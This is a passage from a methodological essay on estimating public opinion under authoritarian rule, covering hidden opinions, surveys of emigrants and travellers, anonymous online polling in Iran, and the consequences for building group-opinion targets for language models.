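A target for "rural pensioners" built from direct answers could thus reflect gratitude to officials that the pensioners don't feel. But the two sets of answers came from different surveys a year apart, and a list experiment gives noisier estimates. Li and colleagues show that some methods for studying change, such as following the same people over time, bring direct answers closer to the list results. These methods cancel out bias that stays constant within a person. They can show whether a pension raised someone's trust, but not how much trust that person has, so they can't produce a target.

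### When groups hide opposite opinions

In the cases so far, everyone who misreports their views has shifted them towards the government's. In an opposition stronghold, the government's supporters may be the ones who keep quiet, because they fear their neighbours more than the police. Hatz and Randahl (2024), in *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups*, use the term *non-uniform polarity* for cases where the direction of the bias differs between groups, or where only some groups have a reason to hide their views.

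A hypothetical country has two regions of equal population. In the loyal region, true support for the government is 70%, but half of the opponents claim to be supporters, so reported support is 85%. In the rebellious region, true support is 40%, but three in eight supporters hide their support, so reported support is 25%. True and reported support both average 55% nationally.

| Region | True support | Reported support | Error in points |
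|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 70% | 85% | +15 |
| Rebellious | 40% | 25% | −15 |
| Whole country | 55% | 55% | 0 |

Here the national mean is correct even though both regional targets are wrong. The regional targets show a gap of 60 points, when the true gap is 30. A national list experiment would give the same result as the direct question, so researchers might conclude that nobody was lying.

Hatz and Randahl tested this situation by simulating surveys of 2,000 people in two groups. In both groups, 25% held the opinion, but it was embarrassing to admit in one and embarrassing to deny in the other. The estimated bias for the whole sample shrank quickly towards zero, even when the second group was fairly small. The ordinary list estimate still gave the right overall share, but a more precise method that also uses the direct answers overestimated it, because that method assumes that nobody falsely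 claims the sensitive opinion.

No existing test reliably detects the problem. A standard check of list experiments flagged a problem once the second group made up about a quarter of the sample, but it could not identify which assumption had failed. It flagged nothing when the topic was sensitive for only one group. Hatz and Randahl advise researchers to consider beforehand which groups might have different fears, and to analyse them separately.

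That takes a lot of respondents, because even with 1,000 people per region, a list experiment could easily miss the 15-point errors in the example. Hatz and Randahl acknowledge that no real list experiment has yet shown opposite biases with statistical certainty. They suspect that researchers mistake such results for failed experiments and don't publish them.

### Regions and questions missing from the data

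Some groups have no target because nobody interviewed them. Pew Research Center's *Summary of survey sample details* (2023) lists which of mainland China's 31 provincial units each major survey left out.

| WVS in China | Units covered | Share of adults covered | Units left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 23 | 85% | Chongqing, Gansu, Inner Mongolia, Jilin, Qinghai, Sichuan, Tianjin, Tibet |
| 2012 | 24 | 92% | Hainan, Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Tianjin, Tibet, Xinjiang, Yunnan |
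| 2018 | 29 | 98% | Tibet, Xinjiang |

The 2018 omission of Tibet and Xinjiang has little effect on the national mean. Even if every adult in the two regions disagreed with everyone else in China, including them would move a percentage by only about two points. But the omission makes the data unusable for a Uyghur target, because nearly all of China's Uyghurs live in Xinjiang. Multilevel regression can't make up for the missing answers. With n = 0, the weight w on the region's own answers is zero, so the estimate for Xinjiang would be predicted entirely from people in other provinces.

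Of the 17 survey rounds that Pew Research Center lists, only the 2010 Chinese General Social Survey covered all 31 of mainland China's provincial-level units. Li and colleagues took their direct answers from a survey that left out six of these units, including four of the five autonomous regions for ethnic minorities. Their finding that bias is similar across groups is therefore weak evidence about the places where fear is probably greatest.

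In Myanmar, the World Values Survey covered 11 of 15 states and regions, which hold 91% of the population. The organisers excluded Kachin, Kayah and Chin states from the start, partly because of conflict and partly to save money, since few people live there. They planned 60 interviews in Rakhine State but replaced it with another region near the end of fieldwork because of fighting between the army and local forces. Rakhine is the home of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, many of whom the army drove out in 2017.

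Organisers also remove questions. The World Values Survey's *Survey Methodology Report* for Egypt lists 35 core questions that interviewers left out as "sensitive for security reasons or for cultural reasons". The survey's *Master Survey Questionnaire* shows that five of these concern confidence in the armed forces, the police, the courts, the government and elections. Others cover corruption, government surveillance, army rule, belief in God, homosexuality and sex before marriage.

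Egyptians were not asked about their confidence in the government, so a score for Egypt from this wave can't reflect how well a model represents that confidence, and there are no refusals to serve as a warning. The Egyptian team also replaced 17 of its 150 sampling points for security reasons, which makes regional targets less reliable even where a region appears in the data.

The Chinese survey kept the question about confidence in the government. But *World Values Survey* (2023), in the International Household Survey Network's catalogue, lists no variables in the Chinese file for voting in national elections or for a series of questions on how fairly elections are conducted, and it gives no reason. The Myanmar team deleted questions it considered too sensitive. A group comparison across these three countries can therefore use only the questions asked in all three.

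### Exposure and the choice of groups

Detailed breakdowns can put respondents in danger. The Chinese file that IHSN describes has fields for ethnic group, age, occupation, household size, sampling point, and longitude and latitude. The risk from the coordinates depends on how precisely the WVS recorded them, but even the other fields may be enough to identify someone. In a village where interviewers spoke to 12 people, there may be only one female teacher in her fifties.

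An official can sometimes learn a person's answer without identifying their record. If all eight members of a minority at one sampling point gave the same answer, publishing a figure of 100% reveals what each of them said. A minimum group size helps, but a large group can also suffer if the authorities learn that most of its members oppose them.

The World Values Survey tells interviewers to promise anonymity and to explain that researchers will use answers only in general form. But when someone declines to give a name or phone number, the interviewer still records the household's address for quality control. Members of a small minority have more reason than most to worry about this, so collecting the details needed to set a target for their group may make their answers less honest.

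Someone must also decide which groups get a target. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* cites an older argument that research categories are invented and may mainly serve their inventors. Under authoritarian rule, the state often defines these categories. The Myanmar survey drew its sample using the 2014 census, which did not count people who wanted to register as Rohingya. Poststratification with that census would give them a weight of zero, even if interviewers had reached them.

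Researchers can avoid official categories by grouping people according to their survey answers. *Endogenous Partitions* did this with World Values Survey data from 81 countries, choosing groups to minimize disagreement among their members. These groups reduced internal disagreement about ten times as much as grouping by predefined traits such as gender did, partly because the method was designed to maximize that reduction.

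Under authoritarian rule, this method puts a frightened opponent who gives the same answers as a supporter in the supporters' group, and nothing in the data would separate them. Such groups are also hard to use in a chatbot. Users may mention their country or religion, but they can't say which statistical cluster they belong to, so a developer would have to infer their opinions before choosing a target for them.

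## Surveying people who have left the country

A survey of Russian emigrants should contain fewer false answers than one inside Russia, because a Russian in Berlin can criticise Vladimir Putin to an interviewer without expecting the police at his door. But the opinion he would have hidden at home may also be the reason he left. In *Introduction* (2019), an overview of surveys of Russian elites, Rivera and Zimmerman recall the political scientist Robert Axelrod's point that researchers on Soviet emigrants had "people in the Soviet Union" as their population but "people outside" it as their sample.

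The size of the error depends on how strongly opinion affects who leaves. Let t be the true share of government supporters at home, and let an opponent be k times as likely as a supporter to end up in the emigrant sample. If emigrants answer honestly, the share of supporters among them is

e = t / [t + k(1 − t)].

If 60% of people at home support the government and opponents are four times as likely to leave (k = 4), the share of emigrants who support it is e = 0.6/(0.6 + 4 × 0.4), or 27%. The number of emigrants doesn't affect this result. A researcher who finds 27% support among emigrants can't work back to 60% without knowing k. If k were 2, true support would be 43%, and if k were 8, it would be 75%. Interviewing emigrants mostly replaces one unknown, the share of opponents inside the country who lie (f), with another, k.

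### Why emigrants differ from people who stay

People emigrate only if they are willing and able to, and their opinions can affect both. Critics of the government may be keener to go, but some groups are more likely than others to have a passport, savings and a foreign language, and governments also choose whom to let out. The Soviet authorities refused exit to people they did not want Western intelligence agencies to question, according to the economist James Millar (1984), in *Politics, Work and Daily Life in the USSR*. This kept well-informed people out of every emigrant sample, whatever they thought of the government.

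Opinions also change after people leave. Someone who has spent three years reading a free press may judge the old government by things she learned abroad. Her new view may be better informed, but a target is supposed to represent people who haven't had that experience. Asking her what she thought before she left avoids this problem only if she remembers correctly, and people easily adjust their memories to fit what they think now. Her memories also don't show how opinion at home has changed since she left.

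Emigration reduces f, but not necessarily to zero, because fear can persist after people leave. Millar directed a large survey of Soviet emigrants in the United States. Those who refused an interview most often said that it might harm relatives in the Soviet Union or spoil those relatives' chances of leaving. Before the survey, some specialists predicted that emigrants would also suspect the KGB, the Soviet secret police, of infiltrating it.

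### Two surveys of Soviet emigrants

In 1950–51, researchers from Harvard University questioned Soviet citizens who had ended up in Western Europe after the Second World War and refused to go home. Many were still in displaced persons camps. Almost 3,000 people filled in the long written questionnaire for this study, the Harvard Project on the Soviet Social System, which the US Air Force funded. Millar reports that the findings held up well when the Soviet Union later released more data and admitted foreign visitors, even though the sample had looked very poor. The war had disrupted most respondents' Soviet lives ten or more years earlier, and all of them hoped the West would let them stay, which gave them a reason to exaggerate their dislike of communism.

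Millar's own study, the Soviet Interview Project, had a better list to draw from. Tens of thousands of Soviet citizens, most of them Jewish, moved to the United States in the 1970s and early 1980s, and resettlement agencies kept records of them. According to *The SIP General Survey Sample* (Anderson and Silver 1986), the team listed 33,618 adults who had arrived between January 1979 and April 1982. It drew a sample and removed people who had died, fallen seriously ill or left the United States, after which 3,551 remained. Of these, 2,793 completed an interview, a response rate of 79%. Another 647 refused or broke off, and the team could not find 91.

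The researchers had a list, so they could control whom they approached instead of relying on volunteers or on respondents' friends, as some surveys do. But the people on the list were very unlike the Soviet population. Jews made up 98% of the list and less than 1% of that population. Almost everyone on it came from a city of at least 100,000 people, while only 38% of Soviet citizens lived in cities that size.

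The team therefore gave up on representing the whole country and defined a *referent population*, the part of the home population that a sample of emigrants can reasonably represent. Here it was the adult European population of large and medium-sized Soviet cities. It excluded villagers and most of the Muslim nationalities of Central Asia, because the list contained too few of them or none.

To make the sample more like this population, the team selected every known non-Jew on the list and gave people with less schooling or from under-represented regions a higher chance of selection. They then weighted the sample by age, education and region, which made the match closer.

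| | Everyone on the list | Respondents | Respondents, weighted | Referent population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some higher education | 44% | 42% | 27% | 27% |
| From the Russian republic | 24% | 46% | 53% | 61% |
| From Ukraine, Belorussia or Moldavia | 64% | 35% | 25% | 21% |

Some of the weights were large. Only 15 respondents were aged 21 to 30 and had not finished secondary school, and together they counted as 94 people. One of them, the only one from the Russian republic, would have counted as 57 people if the team had not merged regions for this group. The average weights that Anderson and Silver publish imply an *effective sample size* (the size of an unweighted random sample that would give the same precision) of at most about 1,840, a third less than the number of interviews.

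Weighting could not change the fact that everyone in the sample had emigrated and most were Jewish, so the team had to test whether either fact biased the results.

### Testing emigrants for bias

To limit the effect of life in America on their answers, interviewers asked people about their *last normal period* in the Soviet Union. This was the five years before the person applied to emigrate or before plans to leave began to disrupt their life, whichever came first. Interviewers marked the period on a chart of the person's life and pointed to it whenever a question referred to it. On average, the period had ended 53 months before the interview.

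The sample included 192 cases of relatives who had shared a household both in the Soviet Union and in America. Interviewers questioned most of them separately, either at the same time or one straight after the other, so that they couldn't discuss their answers in between. Their accounts agreed closely on living space, household spending and a spouse's income. Husbands and wives also gave similar answers about how satisfied they had been with their housing, jobs and medical care. This agreement is good evidence that the accounts are accurate on facts such as living space, but weaker evidence that they are accurate on attitudes, since a couple who have talked about the old country for four years may have revised their memories together.

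The team also asked why people had left. Respondents could give several reasons, and 48% named family or friends, 46% religion or ethnicity, 43% politics and 27% the economy. Fewer than 2% had taken part in strikes or public protests during their last normal period. Most respondents strongly favoured private farming, but they favoured public medical care just as strongly. They weren't all dissidents, and many had simply followed a relative who wanted to go. These followers are useful because their opinions had less to do with leaving. If they answer a question the same way as the people who decided to leave, k is probably close to 1 for that question.

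Another member of the team, Donna Bahry, tested for ethnic bias by dividing respondents into five groups, from people who saw themselves only as Jewish to people who were mostly Russian. The groups differed on questions about nationality and discrimination, but hardly at all on whether farming or medical care should be private. This suggests that having mostly Jewish respondents didn't much affect the survey's results on general political and economic questions. It doesn't show that people who stayed would have given the same answers, because all five groups had emigrated.

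The researchers had only official statistics for that comparison. Respondents reported 13.5 square metres of housing per person, against an official urban average of 12.9. They reported working 40.0 hours a week, against 40.6, and their families averaged 3.4 people, against 3.2. The close match suggests that the emigrants had lived ordinary urban lives. Their opinions could still have been unusual, and there were no trustworthy official figures on opinion to compare them with.

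### Why relations are safer than shares

Millar warned that the survey's percentages would probably be misleading as estimates for the Soviet population. He and his colleagues had more confidence in relationships between traits, such as whether support for the government falls as education rises.

A survey of emigrants can underestimate support for a government and still show correctly which groups support it more. Suppose 40% of graduates and 70% of other people support the government, and that opponents in both groups are four times as likely as supporters to emigrate. Among emigrants, support will be 14% for graduates and 37% for everyone else. Both figures are far below support at home, but graduates are still the more critical group. The odds ratio, a standard measure of how strongly two traits are related, is also unchanged, at 3.5 both at home and abroad.

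This works only if k is similar in every group. Suppose graduates who oppose the government are reluctant to give up good careers, so they are only twice as likely to leave as graduates who support it. Among non-graduates, opponents are ten times as likely to leave as supporters. Among emigrants, 25% of graduates and 19% of non-graduates then support the government, which reverses the order of the two groups.

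The two Soviet surveys may contain a real example. In the Harvard Project, the young and well educated were the most supportive of the Soviet system. In Millar's survey three decades later, this group was the most critical, even though its members reported enjoying more than their share of the material benefits. Millar attributes the reversal to a change in Soviet society, where young people no longer compared the present with Stalin's time. He may be right, but the first group of emigrants left during a world war and the second by applying for visas. If education affected who left in one period differently than in the other, selection could explain some of the reversal.

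Shares measured among emigrants can still serve as upper or lower limits when researchers know the direction of the bias. Fewer than 30% of the emigrants had ever read *samizdat*, the illegal literature that Soviet dissidents copied and passed around. People who emigrated were probably more likely to read it than people who stayed, so Millar concludes that the share in the general population was lower. Similarly, if opponents are more likely to leave than supporters, support among emigrants is a lower limit on support at home. In the example at the start of this section, researchers could conclude only that support was at least 27%, while the true figure was 60%.

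### Questioning travellers who had to go home

Radio Liberty, an American-funded station that broadcast to the Soviet Union, wanted to know how many people were listening. It could not run surveys there, so its researchers interviewed Soviet citizens who were visiting the West. Eugene Parta (2007) describes more than 50,000 of these interviews, conducted between 1972 and 1990, in *Measuring the Audience to Western Broadcasters in the USSR*. Parta directed the research unit, so he was judging his own work.

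Surveying travellers avoids some of the problems with surveying emigrants. Soviet travellers had come straight from the country, so they had little to forget and little time to change their minds. But the state had screened them for loyalty before letting them out, so opponents were less likely than supporters to be in the sample, which puts k below 1. About a quarter were members of the Communist Party, compared with 9% of Soviet adults, according to *SAAOR Survey Methodology* (2007), an appendix to Parta's study.

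They also had more to fear than emigrants, because they were going home and often travelled in supervised groups. In the 1970s many would not agree to a formal interview, so interviewers from independent institutes brought up radio and television in ordinary conversation and filled in the questionnaire afterwards. This probably made people more candid, but it meant not telling them that they were taking part in a survey, and the answers depended on the interviewer's memory. Standard questionnaires became practical only in the mid-1980s, when supervision loosened.

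To estimate listening across the Soviet population from the survey of travellers, the researchers used a computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described in *The MIT Mass Media Computer Simulation Methodology* (2007). The model divided the population into cells by age, education, sex, urban or rural residence, and region. Soviet census tables did not give the size of every cell, so the model estimated the missing sizes by rescaling a table until its rows and columns matched the known totals. It estimated the share of listeners in each cell in a similar way, multiplied that share by the cell's population, and added up the results.

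Weighting could not correct for differences in loyalty between travellers and non-travellers in the same demographic group. The estimates were also weak for elderly women in villages, who were rare among travellers despite being numerous in the population. Like Millar's team, the researchers narrowed the population they studied to fit their sample. From 1986 they tracked trends only among educated urban adults, about a quarter of the population, because their data on this group were the most reliable.

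Unlike Millar's team, they could eventually compare opinions with surveys from inside the country. *Data Validation* (2007), another appendix to the study, lists the results.

| Question | Travellers | Surveys inside the USSR |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable to the dissident Andrei Sakharov, 1981 | 19% | 20% |
| Unfavourable to Sakharov, 1981 | 35% | 30% |
| Support Poland's Solidarity movement, 1980–81 | 26% | 32% |
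| Oppose Solidarity, 1980–81 | 47% | 55% |
| Support Mikhail Gorbachev, about 1989 | 78% | 79% |
| Heard any Western station in the past year, 1990 | 29% | 30% and 33% |
| Heard Radio Liberty in the past year, 1990 | 19% | 13% and 14% |

Most of these figures are close, considering how strange the method was. The worst match is for Radio Liberty, which estimated its own audience to be about a third larger than the higher of the two Soviet estimates. People inside the country may have hesitated to admit listening to it, or the travellers may not have been typical of the population.

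It is less clear what the good matches prove. The polls on Sakharov and Solidarity came from Soviet social scientists who also worked questions into conversations, mostly in and around Moscow, without a random sample. Both methods could have missed the same people. When travellers and people at home give the same answers, both groups may be honest, or both may be hiding their views to the same degree. The comparison shows that a traveller sample can reproduce what a survey at home would have found, which was what Radio Liberty needed. In a country where the WVS already interviews people, a traveller sample could also reproduce the false answers they give.

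The same unit also questioned more than 25,000 emigrants. The emigrants had listened to Western radio at twice the rate of travellers, so the researchers did not use them to estimate the size of the audience. They were still a good guide to which stations listeners chose. Among listeners in 1990, both groups ranked the stations in the same order. Radio Liberty reached 65% of traveller listeners and 61% of emigrant listeners, and the Voice of America reached 42% and 38%.

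### How different are people who want to leave?

A more direct way to estimate selection is to ask people still living in the country whether they would like to leave, and compare those who would with those who wouldn't. Docquier, Tansel and Turati did this in *Do Emigrants Self-Select along Cultural Traits?* (2017), using Gallup World Poll interviews from 17 countries in the Middle East, North Africa and nearby regions, including Iran, Egypt and Syria.

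The religiosity index was based on two questions, whether religion is an important part of a person's daily life and whether the person attended a religious service in the past week. It runs from 0 for the most religious to 1 for the least. People who wanted to move to countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, averaged 0.259, and people who wanted to stay averaged 0.225. The native populations of OECD countries averaged 0.612. Would-be emigrants were therefore less religious than people who wanted to stay, but much closer to them than to the native populations of OECD countries.

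If the index were the share of people who aren't religious, these figures would put k at about 1.2. The squared gap between the two groups is about 0.001, compared with 0.009 between the United States and the United Kingdom on Libovický's measure. Docquier and colleagues calculated that the average religiosity of these countries would hardly change if everyone who wanted to move to an OECD country did so.

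People who wanted to move to North America were more strongly selected than those who preferred Europe, while those who wanted to go to Turkey or to countries outside the OECD showed no clear selection. In the five countries most affected by the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in late 2010, selection by religiosity became much weaker afterwards. The study doesn't establish why, but a possible reason is that when a country becomes dangerous for everyone, less religious people are no longer the main ones with a reason to leave. Views on women's rights mattered only among people under 31, single women, and people from countries with a Sunni minority.

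This is encouraging for emigrant samples, but the wish to leave often doesn't lead to migration. About 24% of people said they would like to move abroad permanently, while only 2.9% were planning to do so within a year. Across countries, the correlation between the wish to leave and actual migration was 0.435, so one explains only about a fifth of the variation in the other.

Selection also seems to get stronger as people get closer to leaving. The researchers' estimates imply that someone one standard deviation less religious than average has 16% higher odds of wanting to move to the OECD and 28% higher odds of having a concrete plan to do so. People from the region who already lived in OECD countries were closer still to the natives, but this group included only 282 people, and they may have become less religious after they arrived. If the pattern is real, a survey of people who want to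 leave understates how unusual actual emigrants are.

The study also relies on direct questions. Some respondents may have hidden a lack of faith, a wish to leave, or both, which could make selection look weaker or stronger than it is. Religiosity differs from opposition to a government, so k could be far above 1.2 for political opinions, especially when people leave for political reasons.

### Russians who left after 2022

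Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 caused an exodus of this kind. Between 800,000 and 900,000 people left Russia in the following months, and about 650,000 were still abroad in 2024, according to a press release on idw, a German science news service. The largest effort to survey them is OutRush, which Emil Kamalov and Ivetta Sergeeva began at the European University Institute in Florence.

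OutRush has no list of Russian emigrants to sample from. *Migration, Integration, and Activism Among Russian Emigrants*, a summary from the Stanford research centre CDDRL, reports that the survey's fourth wave, in 2024, questioned nearly 8,600 emigrants who had taken part before, followed a link from a friend or social media, or come through partners such as Telegram news channels. It argues that the sample is probably representative of emigrants anyway, because it covers people of different ages, sexes and levels of education. But this variety doesn't show that the sample is representative, because readers of opposition news can differ politically from other emigrants of the same age and schooling.

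The project recruited 2,758 people in its 2024 sample through paid advertisements on Telegram, Facebook and Instagram. Meduza (2025), a Russian news site in exile, reports that this group was less skewed towards politically active people than the group recruited through the media. The makeup of the sample therefore depends on how people were recruited as well as on who decided to emigrate.

OutRush respondents were younger, more educated and more politically active than Russians in general, The Moscow Times reported in *15% of Russians Who Fled War, Mobilization Have Returned* (2023). Weighting could correct for age and education, but a census doesn't record activism. Returns to Russia may also skew the sample, because more than 15% of those who fled had gone back at the time, and those who remain abroad may be the ones most opposed to the government.

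Researchers disagree about whether emigrants who left at different times hold different views. Face-to-face surveys in five host countries, organised by the Berlin research institute ZOiS (2024), found that many of those who left straight after the invasion opposed the war and the Kremlin, but that this was far less true of people who left later. The online journal Russia.Post published the opposite conclusion, that people who fled mobilisation in autumn 2022 think like those who left in the spring. Different recruitment may explain the disagreement, since the waves will look alike if a survey mostly attracts critical people from each one. If ZOiS is right, k fell within a single year, and a survey's results would depend on the mix of departure dates in its sample.

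Behaviour changed after departure. In an early OutRush survey of 1,565 people, the share who had helped Ukrainian refugees rose from 4% before the invasion to 29% after it, according to an article in Russia.Post. Much of this increase could reflect need and opportunity rather than new opinions, since the war created the refugees and Russia has made supporting Ukraine a crime.

The most useful comparison for setting a target comes from the sociologist Lyubov Borusyak, who spent almost a year polling Russian opponents of the war, both those who left the country and those who stayed. She found the two groups similar in education, attitudes and lifestyle. This suggests that emigrants may be a reasonable guide to the values of a narrower group, Russians who oppose the war. The national average hides this group's views, and its members have the most reason to conceal them at home. But Borusyak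 polled only opponents, so her results can't show how common they are in Russia.

### Emigrants in human-feedback data

Developers also train language models on people's ratings of the models' replies, and the raters can include emigrants without anyone planning it. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains such ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who talked to 21 models, often about values or controversial subjects.

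PRISM records country of birth and country of residence separately. Its participants were born in 75 countries but live in 38, and most of the authoritarian states where participants were born are not among the 38.

| Country | Participants born there | Participants living there |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 6 | 0 |
| China | 4 | 0 |
| Venezuela | 3 | 0 |
| Vietnam | 2 | 0 |
| Belarus | 1 | 0 |
| Cuba | 1 | 0 |

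Kirk and colleagues recruited PRISM's participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. To avoid a bias towards expatriates, they accepted only people whose profiles said they lived in the country where they were born. But some profiles were wrong or out of date. In PRISM's questionnaire, 179 participants, or 12%, gave different countries of birth and residence, and the researchers kept them in the study.

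The 12% is a small problem for the dataset as a whole but a large one for the regional comparisons, because the researchers grouped people by region of birth. The "Asia" group has 60 members, but only 18 participants lived in Asia, all of them in Japan or South Korea. So about seven in ten of the group had left Asia. The "Middle East" group has a different problem, because 47 of its 50 members were born in Israel.

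The PRISM researchers publish both country of birth and country of residence, so anyone who uses the dataset can see the difference. But a later user might keep only the country of birth and describe the result as Chinese or Russian preferences. PRISM remains in use, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists it among resources for countries and regions, though it notes that the detailed profiles allow users to separate groups. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a competing dataset, criticises PRISM as heavily Western and too small for training models on particular countries. The 530 people who returned for a follow-up study, *PRISM-X* (2026), were born in 52 countries but lived in only 32.

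*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) used stricter screening, keeping only people who had lived their whole lives in the country where they were born, which left 60 Indians and 58 Americans. The same rule would remove every Russian, Chinese and Venezuelan participant from PRISM. That would make the dataset more accurate about whom it represents, but it would still include nobody living in those countries.

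## Anonymous online surveys inside the country

Emigrants can speak freely, but they differ from the people who stayed. Anonymous online surveys are meant to get equally honest answers from people still in the country, who respond on a phone or computer without an interviewer and without giving their names. The best-known surveys of this kind come from the Group for Analyzing and Measuring Attitudes in Iran (GAMAAN), a research foundation in the Netherlands that the political scientist Ammar Maleki directs.

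GAMAAN's results differ sharply from those of conventional surveys. In Iran's 2020 World Values Survey, 69% of respondents said religion was very important in their lives, compared with 22% in GAMAAN's June 2026 survey.

### From shared links to random invitations

GAMAAN began testing its method in 2019 by spreading questionnaire links on social media. GAMAAN says it started chains of sharing in many networks, watched who was answering, and started new chains when a group had too few respondents. For a survey in February 2022, it used Telegram channels and Instagram pages with 10,000 to 100,000 followers, including pro-government ones. But people tend to forward a political survey to friends who agree with them, and people with a special interest in the topic are more likely to take part. Maleki (2022) acknowledges both problems in *Iranians’ Attitudes Toward Political Systems*.

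The group therefore moved to Psiphon, a tool that Iranians use to get around internet censorship. Psiphon shows the invitation to a random selection of its connected users. Using such a tool is hardly a sign of dissent in Iran, where the authorities have at times blocked ordinary apps such as WhatsApp. *Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War* (Maleki, 2026) cites figures showing that 85% of the population is online and that 84% of internet users rely on circumvention tools.

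The change took several years. In *Iranians’ Attitudes Toward the 2024 Snap Presidential Election* (Maleki, 2024), 66% of respondents came through Psiphon and most of the rest through social media. By June 2026, 97% came through Psiphon and nearly all the others through two similar tools. The table adds two more surveys, from GAMAAN's *Iranians' Attitudes Toward Religion* (2020) and *Success in the 12 Day-War*. The last column shows the number of usable answers divided by the effective sample size.

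| Survey | Main route to respondents | Usable answers | Effective sample size | Loss factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Social media | 39,981 | 1,911 | 20.9 |
| February 2022 | Social media and Psiphon | 16,850 | 1,498 | 11.2 |
| June 2024 | Psiphon, some social media | 77,216 | 20,492 | 3.8 |
| September 2025 | Psiphon | 30,372 | 6,527 | 4.7 |
| June 2026 | Psiphon | 31,450 | 6,211 | 5.1 |

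Random invitations seem to produce a less lopsided sample, although the comparison is inexact because GAMAAN changed its weighting too. The share of graduates fell from 81% in February 2022 to 68% in June 2026, but the share of men only fell from 81% to 77%. Respondents in their twenties became scarcer, falling from 16% of the 2022 sample to 6% of the 2024 one.

People who accept a random invitation also aren't necessarily a random sample. Maleki said in an interview with Research Live (2022) that Psiphon distributed links to hundreds of thousands of people. If half a million people had seen the June 2026 invitation, the 31,450 usable answers would come from about 6% of them. Maleki doesn't say how many people saw that invitation, so nobody outside GAMAAN can work out the survey's response rate.

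### How 31,450 answers became 6,211

The June 2026 sample was 77% male, 95% urban and 68% university-educated. GAMAAN wants to describe literate Iranians aged 15 and over, who are 52% male, 80% urban and 26% university-educated. To close the gaps, Maleki used *raking*, a form of weighting that adjusts one trait at a time.

Raking might start with sex. Women are 22.8% of the sample but 47.8% of the population, so each woman's weight rises to 0.478/0.228 = 2.1 and each man's falls to 0.68. The program then adjusts for education, giving more weight to people without a degree and less to graduates. This usually upsets the balance between men and women a little, because the two sexes don't have the same mix of education. The program therefore repeats the adjustments until the sample matches the population on every trait at once. Maleki raked on sex, age group, education, urban or rural residence,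 and province.

Unequal weights cost precision, because a few heavily weighted people then have a large influence on the result. If w is each person's weight, the effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

When all the weights are equal, this is just the number of respondents, n. To see what one trait costs, let s be a group's share of the sample and p its share of the population. Everyone in the group gets the weight p/s. The weights then add up to n, and their squares add up to n × Σ(p²/s), so

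n / n_eff = Σ(p²/s).

For education, the loss factor is 0.744²/0.321 + 0.256²/0.679 = 1.82. Correcting for education alone would reduce the effective sample size to about 17,300. The same formula gives the loss factor for each of the other traits.

| Trait | Example group | Share of sample | Share of population | Loss factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women | 22.8% | 47.8% | 1.35 |
| Province | Tehran | 33.6% | 18.5% | 1.47 |
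| Residence | Rural | 4.8% | 20.3% | 1.52 |
| Age | 15 to 29 | 8.1% | 28.4% | 1.59 |
| Education | No degree | 32.1% | 74.4% | 1.82 |

Multiplying the five factors gives 8.8, which would be the total loss if the traits were unrelated in the sample. The actual loss was 31,450/6,211 = 5.1, probably smaller because the traits overlap. Villagers are less likely to have degrees, so giving more weight to people without degrees also raises the rural share and reduces the rural correction needed.

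An effective sample of 6,211 has a margin of error of about 1.2 points. Maleki reports a more cautious 3 points. Both figures cover only chance error and rely on the usual assumption behind weighting, that people in the sample think like others of the same age, sex, education and region. But people's politics may well affect whether they answer a political survey.

GAMAAN's data show that this can happen. In the February 2022 sample, only 8.1% had voted in 2017 for Ebrahim Raisi, the hardline candidate who later became president, or for a minor candidate whom Maleki groups with him, compared with 28.8% in the official result. Maleki therefore weighted on past votes too, which raised the share to 26.2%. In 2024, the sample contained slightly too many supporters of the Supreme Leader, so he reduced their share to about 11%, a figure he took from earlier GAMAAN surveys and from other institutes.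 This corrects the imbalance only if those earlier surveys were right. The June 2026 weighting did not use any political trait.

Some groups remain too small to weight well. Only 136 respondents came from Sistan and Baluchistan, the home of much of Iran's Baluch minority. The province made up 0.4% of the sample but has 2.6% of the population, so weighting counted each respondent there as about six people. If weights vary as much within the province as in the whole sample, the 136 responses are about as precise as 27 unweighted ones. A provincial percentage then has a margin of error of 19 points, which makes it too imprecise to use as a separate target. Speakers of minority languages are also underrepresented. Even after weighting, 70% of respondents spoke Farsi at home, compared with 60% in the reference work Maleki uses as a check. In 2022 the figure was 63%, so the newer method did worse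 on this measure.

### The gap on religion

GAMAAN included a few WVS questions in its survey to check the sample. It expected the two surveys to get similar answers to harmless questions and different answers to sensitive ones. The table shows the share of respondents who called each item very important.

| | WVS, 2020 | GAMAAN, February 2022 | GAMAAN, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 93.9% | 89.5% | 88.9% |
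| Work | 78.0% | 81.7% | 78.2% |
| Friends | 28.6% | 28.7% | 34.0% |
| Religion | 69.4% | 30.8% | 22.2% |

At the other end of the scale, 4.2% told the WVS that religion was not at all important, compared with 42.9% who told GAMAAN so in 2026. The WVS's weights don't explain the difference. In the unweighted count listed by IHSN, 1,057 of 1,499 respondents (70.5%) said religion was very important.

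On Libovický's scale from 0 to 1, the average importance of religion is about 0.86 in the WVS and 0.39 in the 2026 survey. A language model that matched one survey perfectly would have a squared gap of about 0.22 from the other. The United States and the United Kingdom are 0.009 apart on average.

Maleki takes the table as evidence that his sample is valid and that face-to-face interviews can't measure sensitive opinions in Iran. Agreement on family and work is weak support for the first claim. If government supporters and opponents value family about equally, a sample with far too many opponents will still produce an accurate result on family. The same goes for employment and health insurance, which GAMAAN also checks. These comparisons can expose a bad sample, but they can't show that a sample has the right political mix.

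The gap on religion has three main explanations. Respondents may have been afraid to tell a WVS interviewer that they weren't religious. GAMAAN may attract people who are less religious than others of the same age and education. Or Iranians may have changed their minds between 2020 and 2026.

Change over time probably explains the least. GAMAAN's figure was already 30.8% in February 2022, so at least 38.6 points of the 47-point gap existed less than two years after the WVS interviews, which would be extraordinarily fast for a real change. In GAMAAN's June 2020 results, from within months of the WVS fieldwork, only 32% of respondents identified as Shia Muslims and 60% said they did not observe the duty to pray. These were different questions, but the answers make a sudden loss of faith after 2020 an unlikely explanation. The later drop from 30.8% to 22.2% may be real or may come from the new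 recruitment and weighting.

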